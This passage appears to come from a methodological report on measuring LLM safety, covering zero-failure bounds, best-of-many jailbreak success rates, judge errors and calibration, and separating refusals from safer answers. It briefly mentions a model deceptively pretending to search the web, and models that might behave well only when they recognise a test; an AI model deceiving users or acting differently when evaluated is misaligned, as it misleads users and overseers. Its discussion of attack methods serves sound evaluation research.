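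The rule of three gives a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, which should not be compared with an ordinary estimate. If an old model fails once in 520 prompts, its estimated unsafe rate is 0.19%. If its replacement never fails in 520 prompts, the rule of three gives 0.58%, so comparing the two figures would make the replacement look three times worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against this kind of inconsistency and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

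A Bayesian estimate avoids that problem but depends heavily on the prior. After 520 responses without a failure, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an average rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 0.10%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put what they know into the prior, since neutral priors can disagree and excessive caution can lead to poor decisions later. A developer's results for earlier models are an obvious source for such a prior, although a sceptic may object that using them assumes the new model resembles the old ones.

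### Percentages that depend on one or two responses

A fall from 4 to 3 unsafe responses in 1,000 is a 25% reduction. One more unsafe response from the new model would make the reduction zero, and one fewer would make it 50%. If the two results are independent samples, an exact 95% interval runs from a fall of 89% to a rise to more than four times the original rate. For a fall from 40 to 30, also 25%, the interval runs from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 23%. If the new model has no failures, the relative reduction is 100% however small the test.

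Both problems occur in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared tests made before release with rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT afterwards. Responses that promoted or assisted extremism rose from 0.1 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 2.0 under GPT-5.1, roughly an 18-fold increase. But the whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations, so the starting rate can hardly represent more than one or two cases, and the true increase could be very different. On OpenAI's set of difficult test prompts, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had an unsafe rate of 0% for extremism, so the test showed none of the changes measured in ChatGPT, where the rate rose, fell and rose again.

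### How much evidence a clean result provides

The rule of three shows which rates a clean result makes implausible, but not how strongly the result favours a lower rate over a higher one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the strength of this evidence for a common claim in safety reports, that a model's harm rate has halved. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and it is easy to check.

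Take two hypotheses: the model's harm rate is $p$, or it is $p/2$. Dividing the probability of a clean result under the higher rate by its probability under the lower rate gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

The odds of the higher rate after the test are the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. A ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 would cut them tenfold. To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$, the test needs

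$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-p/2)\right]} \approx \frac{-2\ln\tau}{p}.$$

| Harm rates compared | Clean prompts to halve the odds | Clean prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

These figures agree with the formula. Kaur's text gives 457 prompts for the tenfold update at 1%, but that is slightly too few (the ratio is 0.10003), and the paper's table has the correct 458. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is therefore large enough for a tenfold update at 1%. At 0.1%, 520 prompts without a failure give a ratio of only 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

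The formula leaves out how likely the developer is to get a clean result in the first place. A model whose true rate is 0.5% has only a 10% chance of passing 458 prompts without a failure, and a 50% chance of passing 138. When one rate is half the other, the better model's chance of a clean result is approximately $e^{-np/2}$, the same as the likelihood ratio, so stronger evidence is correspondingly harder to obtain. A developer should therefore plan for some failures. With $k$ of them, the ratio becomes

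$$\Lambda_k = 2^{k}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Each failure roughly doubles the odds of the higher rate, so two failures in 458 prompts would leave a ratio of about 0.4 instead of 0.1.

This analysis also concerns one model and two rates fixed in advance. Showing that one model's failure rate is half another's takes far more data. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test of 1% against 0.5% needs about 3,680 prompts per model to reach 80% power.

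### When one failure outweighs a clean result

With 520 prompts and a choice between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.30, while a single failure multiplies them by 1.54. The failure is the stronger evidence. On a logarithmic scale, a clean result moves the odds by about $-np/2$ and a single failure by about $\ln 2 - np/2$. The two shifts are equal in size when

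$$p = \frac{\ln 2}{n} \approx \frac{0.69}{n},$$

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. Below that rate one failure tells more than a clean result, and above it a clean result tells more.

Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless, and notes that at 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. That comparison is correct on a logarithmic scale but easy to misread, because at 1% the higher rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. At 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single failure is no evidence either way, and the two results support opposite conclusions only below that rate. One reproducible failure nearly settles the separate question of whether a model can produce a particular harmful output at all, which no number of clean responses can do.

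Kaur also derives a limit on what an affordable benchmark can show. If the higher failure rate is below about 0.0014%, a test of at most 100,000 prompts with no failures cannot even halve the odds of that rate. The limit depends on the assumed budget, and larger tests are possible. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 alone. A test seven times larger lowers the limit sevenfold, but the limit is still far above a rate of one failure in a hundred million prompts.

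### Testing the assumption of independence

All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, but similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. For example, 520 prompts might consist of 52 requests, each worded ten ways. In the worst case, the wording never affects the outcome, so zero failures in 520 prompts is only as informative as zero failures in 52, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

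Milder clustering still weakens the evidence noticeably. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from one request to the next. With a correlation of 0.1 between wordings of the same request, zero failures on 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.16 for a 1% failure rate against 0.5%, compared with 0.07 if the prompts were independent. The odds of the 1% rate therefore fall about sixfold instead of nearly fourteenfold. With modest clustering, 520 prompts are still useful at 1%, but the exact sample sizes in the table no longer apply.

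Sampling several responses to the same prompt creates the same difficulty. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023), which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

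### Small rates over many attempts

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of an unsafe response, the probability of at least one in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At an unsafe rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe response is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. But prompts differ, and an average rate does not show how the risk is distributed among them. The table shows three invented models, each with an unsafe rate of 1% on single attempts.

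| How the 1% arises | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Rates vary widely between prompts | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |

The entries are the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response. In the middle row, the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same family to estimate attack success over many attempts from a few attempts per request. A test with one attempt per prompt could not distinguish the three models, however many prompts it contained.

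Real models can also match on one measure of harmful responses and differ on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of them harmfully when always choosing the most likely next word. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama had produced at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

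Part of this increase could come from the judge. If a judge wrongly labelled one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each. An error rate this low hardly affects an ordinary unsafe rate, but it can produce most of the apparent failures when a request counts as failed after a single harmful response, so someone should check the rare positives by hand.

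For a developer with millions of users, the expected number of failures is the failure rate per response times the number of responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation from 100 responses to each of 90 prompts, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures. The paper assumes that responses are independent. Calculating the probability of at least one failure requires this assumption, but calculating the expected number requires only that the average failure rate stay the same in use.

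### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to predict rare failures from tests too small to contain them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's own probability $p$ of producing the unwanted behaviour, which can be measured even when no sampled response shows it. They convert $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the most dangerous prompts, the share $S(\psi)$ scoring above $\psi$ follows

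$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score at which the extended line reaches $S = 1/n$ is the predicted score of the most dangerous prompt among $n$. The risk that at least one of $n$ prompts produces the behaviour is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, the earlier formula with a different probability for each prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For specific harmful outputs, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some errors must have been much larger. Both sets of prompts came from the same generator, which favoured the method.

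*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The method predicted too low a maximum for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. The line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test set. If deployment includes a rare and more dangerous kind that the test set lacks, the highest test scores may not reveal it. A developer who uses such a forecast to claim that a rare failure has become rarer would need to validate the forecast on prompts from actual use.

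Angell and colleagues instead make rare failures common and then correct for having done so. They draw responses from a deliberately less safe version $q$ of the target model $p$ and estimate the harm rate for a request as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,J(y_i),$$

where $J$ is 1 for a harmful response $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the altered model is 50 times as likely to produce therefore counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, however, and 10,000 ordinary samples cannot verify an estimate far below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could move a request's harm rate by several orders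 of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may say little about the next.

Williams and colleagues avoid artificial prompts by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and letting the new model write the next response. For disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for difficult test prompts. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The largest error was for a form of deception in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

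Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten occurrences, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore expect to notice a new kind only if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of responses, or about 20 times in the sample. The rule of three gives a limit nearly seven times lower, but it assumes that a single occurrence is enough. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

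## Audits of what attack success rates measure

A significance test can show that two scores differ by more than chance would explain, but not that they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one. A large enough trial will find a significant difference, but it won't show which drug is better. Chouldechova and colleagues find equivalent comparisons in well-known papers on attack success rates.

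### What a score estimates

Their argument separates the score from the quantity it estimates. Testers calculate the score from particular prompts, particular responses and an imperfect judge. The claim they want to make is about a probability: how often attacks of a certain kind would succeed against the model. Three choices define that probability:

- the success criterion, an exact statement of which responses count as unsafe;
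- the distribution of prompts, meaning the whole population of harmful requests that the test set represents;
- the test conditions, such as the model's settings, the attacker's resources and the number of attempts.

If two tests differ in any of these, they estimate different quantities, even if both papers call the result an attack success rate.

For a comparison to be meaningful, the quantities must be worth comparing, unlike two-year and three-year survival, and each score must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Meeting both requirements is still not enough if the criterion is bad. For example, a tester could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

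The argument applies only to rates that someone wants to compare, not to tests that merely look for an example of a harmful output.

### One attempt or the best of many

One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established attack. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt, chose the most promising one with a scoring model, and counted a success if the judge labelled it unsafe. For the established attack, they generated only one response per prompt. The new attack could have had a higher success rate just because it had more attempts.

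Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 models to find out how much the number of attempts mattered. They used 49 combinations of sampling settings, such as the temperature, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each combination. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

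The two measures diverged because the successes were spread differently across prompts. At low temperatures, most prompts succeeded either nearly every time or never. At higher temperatures, many of the successful prompts became less reliable, while some that had practically no chance of success gained a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but the new small chances add up over 49 attempts. The original paper concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable, which is mostly untrue for a single attempt.

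Repeating a plain request can also succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests produced at least one response judged unsafe. An earlier study had tested 17 attacks on the same model with about 50 attempts each. The best attack reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The five-point gap means little because the two studies used different judges, but a new attack should at least beat repetition.

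The same effect could make a new model appear safer when it isn't. If its developer makes its answers less random, its best-of-49 rate may fall while its single-attempt rate stays the same. Beyer and colleagues therefore ask testers to compare attacks at a fixed budget of attempts or computing time, or to fix the success rate and compare the budgets needed to reach it.

### Which prompts, and in which words

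Some prompts used to test whether models refuse harmful requests are harmless. The 160 prompts in the repetition experiment came from a published test set meant to cover violations of AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asks for an explanation of the paid subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and would not violate it in two. Even without an attack, the models in the original study gave responses that counted as unsafe to between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts. If 10 of the 40 responses counted as unsafe in the invented case were answers to harmless questions, the new model could achieve its entire gain by refusing those ten questions.

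The choice of prompts also varies from paper to paper. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts from larger sets, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them. Two papers can therefore report results on the same benchmark from different prompts. Using a subset saves one team computing time, but later teams must rerun every older method on their own subset for a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues recommend using the full set, or a standard subset that the benchmark's creators define in advance.

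Rewording a fixed list of requests can change the attack success rate. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. No form was consistently the most dangerous. Six of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the original were significant after correction for multiple testing, and most of those six showed fewer unsafe responses to the new form.

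The ranking of two models could depend on the form of the requests. On the original English requests, GPT-4o-mini had an unsafe rate of 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 14.9%. On the Chinese translations, the rates were 13.5% and 7.8%, so the ranking reversed. Both models received identical prompts in each test, and both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, so a claim that one model is safer would have to specify the language.

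Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Zhou and colleagues checked whether random variation could explain this by sending the original requests to two of the models five times each, at temperature zero. The wording of the answers often changed, but not one of the 370 requests moved from safe to unsafe. (Ordinary use involves higher temperatures, where repeats would matter more.)

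For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.8% of requests failed in at least one of the five forms, nearly twice the rate for the original form. This is a best-of-five measure, so it should not be compared with a rate from a single wording. The figure also depends on which five forms the researchers choose, and three of the four new ones relied on the same translation software. Still, the result shows that testing one wording per request misses many failures, and that repeating that wording will not reveal them.

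Models can also be inconsistent on harmless requests. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) found that some models accept one wording of a request and refuse a close paraphrase.

### Settings that change the score

The range of 71% to 85% that Beyer and colleagues obtained for one attack on Llama-3.1-8B came from details that many papers don't report. One is the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. The attack succeeded on 77% of 100 prompts with the template that Meta recommends, and on 85% with the default template in a popular software library. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision gave 71%. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%, which chance can't plausibly explain.

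Errors of this kind can be invisible. Llama 2 begins its answers with a space character that the software removes before anyone reads them. In another experiment by Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeded on 91% of 100 prompts when the test code accounted for that character and 63% when it didn't. The faulty code would have made the model look much safer than it was.

System prompts can also raise or lower the attack success rate. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success rates* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on 520 harmful requests, with and without an instruction to be cautious and harmless. Against a version of Mistral-7B, the instruction cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 16.5% to 8.3% but raised that of another from 8% to 15%. A developer who rewrites the system prompt and retrains the model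 at the same time can't tell from the new score which change was responsible, or whether the result would hold for a different attack.

Few papers check for such effects. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on safety testing and found that 10% used any statistical method to examine their success rates more closely. The figure was about 5% on a stricter count that excluded statistics used for other purposes.

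### Why researchers accept these limits

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the advantages of small test sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for each prompt, so a test set ten times larger would exclude most university groups. Small sets let researchers try more ideas, and 50 prompts are enough to reveal a large effect. A well-chosen subset can also approximate the result of a full test. On MMLU, a knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, 100 selected questions give a reliable estimate of a model's score.

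A similar defence applies to automated judges. Language is ambiguous, no rule will settle every case, and people can't read millions of responses. Researchers keep improving the judges, and other fields have advanced with flawed measurements. Image generation, for example, progressed rapidly while its standard metrics did not match human perception. Some researchers would rather study what happens inside models than perfect a test of their outputs, particularly if future models might behave well only because they recognise the test.

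Shared testing software would remove many of the differences in settings, but universities give little credit for maintaining it, so researchers tend to write their own.

Small, rough tests are useful for finding large effects. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 20%, a few points of error from the template or the judge won't change the conclusion. But these tests don't help a developer who claims a gain of one percentage point, because the error is larger than the gain.

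### Judges that disagree

Giving both models the same judge, as testers usually do, may not be enough to make a comparison fair. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured unsafe rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions, although they were used to judge the same responses.

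The gaps between models also changed. Under one version of the instructions, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 both had an unsafe rate of 3.9%. Under another, the rates were 5.2% for GPT-4.1 and 17.7% for Kimi K2.5. A tester applying either version consistently to both models would therefore have reported a tie or a large difference, depending on the version. Models at the top and bottom of the ranking kept their places.

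Much of the instability came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their unsafe rate moved by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. People also disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text becomes harmful, so the versions of the judge's instructions may simply differ on that question. Without human labels, Zhang could not determine which version was right. Still, the rates in categories such as cybercrime and chemical weapons moved by 3 to 5 points, which is several times larger than a one-point gain.

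Older automated methods of judging responses are often less accurate than language models. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used program that runs many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. Most of its built-in judges look for fixed words or patterns. When the researchers had a language model judge the same responses, the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The built-in judges agreed with a third model, used as the reference, 72% of the time, and the language model agreed with it 89% of the time, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. The reference model matched the human label on 93% of 200 responses.

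An attack success rate can differ greatly from the rate based on human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested automated judges on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the unsafe responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, which implies a rate about 17% too high. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the unsafe responses, and using the weakest would have produced a rate more than 90% too low.

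*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It uses human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five attack methods. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four common judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. However, another judge had already flagged every response in the study as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases, and the judges would be more accurate on a complete test.

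Doubtful cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts, because false alarms add up. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

When comparing two models, it matters most that the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Beyer and colleagues examined this with two popular judges and 5.27 million responses, collected by running ten attacks on 25 models. As they expected, one judge was stricter overall, but the gap between the judges varied by up to 25 points across attacks and 24 across models. It varied even among four models derived from the same original. They had no human labels for these responses, but if the gap between two judges changes from model to model, at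 least one judge must be treating the models unequally.

They recommend reporting results from several judges and having people check about 100 responses for each new method. The human check matters more, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but the human labels contradicted them.

### How judge errors distort a small gain

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. The observed unsafe rate is then

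$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true rate}).$$

Suppose the true numbers of unsafe responses in the invented case are 40 and 30, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The first two rows of the table show the counts it would report on average. The last row describes a model that is no safer than the old one but writes in a style that makes the judge less likely to flag safe responses as unsafe, which raises the specificity to 0.99.

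| Model | Truly unsafe in 1,000 | Unsafe and flagged | Safe but flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 36 | 19.2 | 5.52% |
| New, safer | 30 | 27 | 19.4 | 4.64% |
| New, no safer but easier to judge | 40 | 36 | 9.6 | 4.56% |

The safer model's true reduction of 25% appears as about 16% because the judge raises almost the same number of false alarms for both models, which dilutes the improvement. When the judge's error rates are equal for both models, the observed difference in percentage points is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.88, so these errors can hide a gain but not create one.

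Unequal error rates can create a false difference between models. The model in the last row seems about one point better than the old one despite no real improvement, and it scores slightly better than the model that is truly safer. A larger test would not help, because the false difference would stay at about one point while its p-value shrank.

Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because nearly all the responses are safe. A one-point change in specificity moves the observed rate by 0.96 points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by 0.04.

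A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rates are 46% and 60%, which implies that the judge misses more unsafe responses from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic ways of declining for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models. Safety training often changes how a model declines, so a comparison of an old model with its successor is especially prone to this kind of error.

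### Correcting a score with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

To estimate the judge's error rates, people label a calibration sample of responses, and the tester counts how often the judge's labels match theirs, separately for unsafe and safe responses. Suppose 40 and 30 in 1,000 are the judge's counts rather than the true numbers, and its sensitivity is 0.90. The corrected result then depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

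| Specificity | Old model, corrected | New model, corrected | Fall | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.1 points | 25% |
| 0.99 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 1.1 points | 33% |
| 0.98 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.1 points | 50% |
| 0.97 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1 points | 100% |

The absolute drop in attack success rate, in percentage points, barely changes, but the relative reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. If the judge treats both models alike, the absolute drop is therefore much safer to report.

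A calibration sample of realistic size is too small to show which row is right. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 500 safe responses, the estimated specificity is 0.98, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.964 to 0.989. At the lower end of that interval, the corrected rate for the new model is negative.

The uncertainty in the error rates has to go into the confidence interval, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Write $p$ for the observed rate on $n$ responses, $\theta$ for the true rate, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ for sensitivity and specificity, estimated from $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe responses. The standard approximation is

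$$SE^2 \approx \frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 500 safe and 100 unsafe responses in the calibration sample, the standard error for the old model rises from 0.62 to about 1.0 points. Almost all the calibration error comes from the specificity term, because $\theta$ is small. When failures are this rare, the tester should use most of the labels on safe responses, about 20 for every unsafe one in this example.

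The formula also shows why correction cannot make up for a poor judge. The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A judge with 55% accuracy on a balanced sample has a denominator of 0.10, so the correction multiplies every error in the observed rate by ten.

The same paper points out that one calibration sample can serve several models only if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption is doubtful for an old and a new model with different styles. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids the assumption, but the errors in the two specificity estimates then no longer cancel. With 500 safe responses per model, calibration alone would give the difference between the models a standard error of about 1 point, as large as the gain. Reducing that to a quarter of a point would take nearly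 8,000 safe responses per model, and having people label all 2,000 responses in the test would be easier.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that uses human-labelled responses from the model under test. In its simplest form, the tester takes the share of all responses that the judge labels unsafe and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on a random subset. A refined version weights the judge's labels to reduce the variance of the estimate. Neither version assumes that the judge behaves the same way on different models, but both need new human labels for each model.

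Some papers multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually unsafe. This corrects for false alarms but not for unsafe responses the judge misses, and precision changes with the unsafe rate. In the first table of judge errors, precision is 65% for the old model and 58% for the safer one. A tester who measured precision on the old model and applied it to both would still report a 16% reduction.

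When the gain is small and the test has 1,000 prompts, the remedy that takes the least work is to have people read every response the judge flags, which is 70 responses in the invented case. This removes the false alarms for both models, whatever their styles. The relative reduction is then correct if the judge misses the same share of each model's unsafe responses.

Missed cases are harder to check. With the error rates assumed here, only three or four unsafe responses would remain among the 1,930 the judge passed as safe, so a random sample of 200 would probably contain none. Human labels also contain errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them. If annotators wrongly called even 2% of safe responses unsafe, they would make as many false alarms as the judge in this example.

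## Experiments with harmful and harmless prompts

A model can give fewer unsafe responses because its answers are safer or because it answers fewer prompts, even when the test is large and the judge makes no mistakes. To tell which, a tester needs to know how many prompts each model answered and how each model responds to prompts it should answer.

### Fewer answers or safer answers

Let $A$ mean that the model answers a prompt in substance, and $U$ that its response is unsafe. By the rules of probability,

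$$P(U) = P(A)\,P(U\mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(U\mid \text{not }A).$$

If refusals never count as unsafe, the last term is zero, which leaves the response rate times the conditional unsafe rate, as before. This holds only if testers count a response that declines and then answers anyway as an answer.

In the invented case, the old model answers 200 of the 1,000 dangerous prompts and the new one answers 150. The table also shows two other possible replacements with the same unsafe rate.

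| Model | Answered | Unsafe | Response rate | Conditional unsafe rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| New, answers less | 150 | 30 | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| New, answers as often | 200 | 30 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| New, answers more | 400 | 30 | 40% | 7.5% | 3% |

When the model that answers 150 prompts does answer, its answers are unsafe as often as the old model's, so its whole gain comes from answering fewer prompts. A developer who reports only a fall in unsafe answers from 4% to 3% could have any of the three replacements.

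Often both factors change. If $r$ is the response rate, $c$ the conditional unsafe rate, and a bar marks the average of the old and new values, the change in the unsafe rate $u$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta u = \bar{c}\,\Delta r + \bar{r}\,\Delta c.$$

If a new model answers 180 prompts and 30 of those answers are unsafe, its conditional rate is 16.7%. About 0.37 points of the one-point fall then come from answering fewer prompts and 0.63 from a lower conditional rate.

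This split can still mislead, because the two models may not answer the same prompts. Suppose the old model gave 200 answers, 100 to doubtful prompts and 100 to plainly dangerous ones, and that 10 of the first group and 30 of the second were unsafe. The new model refuses half of the doubtful prompts, which removes 5 unsafe answers, and answers the dangerous ones more carefully, which removes another 5. That leaves 30 unsafe answers in 150. The conditional rate is still 20%, so the formula attributes the entire gain to refusals, although half of it came from safer answers.

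The error can also occur in the opposite direction. If the new model refused half of the dangerous prompts and changed nothing else, it would give 25 unsafe answers out of 150. Its conditional rate would fall to 16.7%, even though none of the answers it still gave would be safer.

To fix this, the tester can compare the models on the prompts that both answered. In the example with the doubtful prompts, both models answered 150 prompts, and unsafe answers on these fall from 35 to 30. The tester can then separately list the prompts that only one model answered, and someone can read them to see whether the refusals were reasonable.

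### Why harmless prompts are needed

Refusing another 50 dangerous prompts may be right, but a model could get the same score by refusing requests regardless of their content. If the developer made the old model refuse every fourth request, it would answer 150 of the dangerous prompts instead of 200, and about 30 of its answers would be unsafe instead of 40.

Only harmless prompts expose this trick. If a model with unsafe rate $u$ and over-refusal rate $o$ starts refusing an extra random fraction $q$ of requests, its rates become

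$$u' = (1-q)\,u, \qquad o' = o + q\,(1-o).$$

If $q$ is one quarter, an over-refusal rate of 5% would rise to almost 29%. If the new model in the invented case also refuses 29% of harmless prompts, its safety training has done no better than random refusal. If it still refuses only 5%, it has learned to identify harmful requests.

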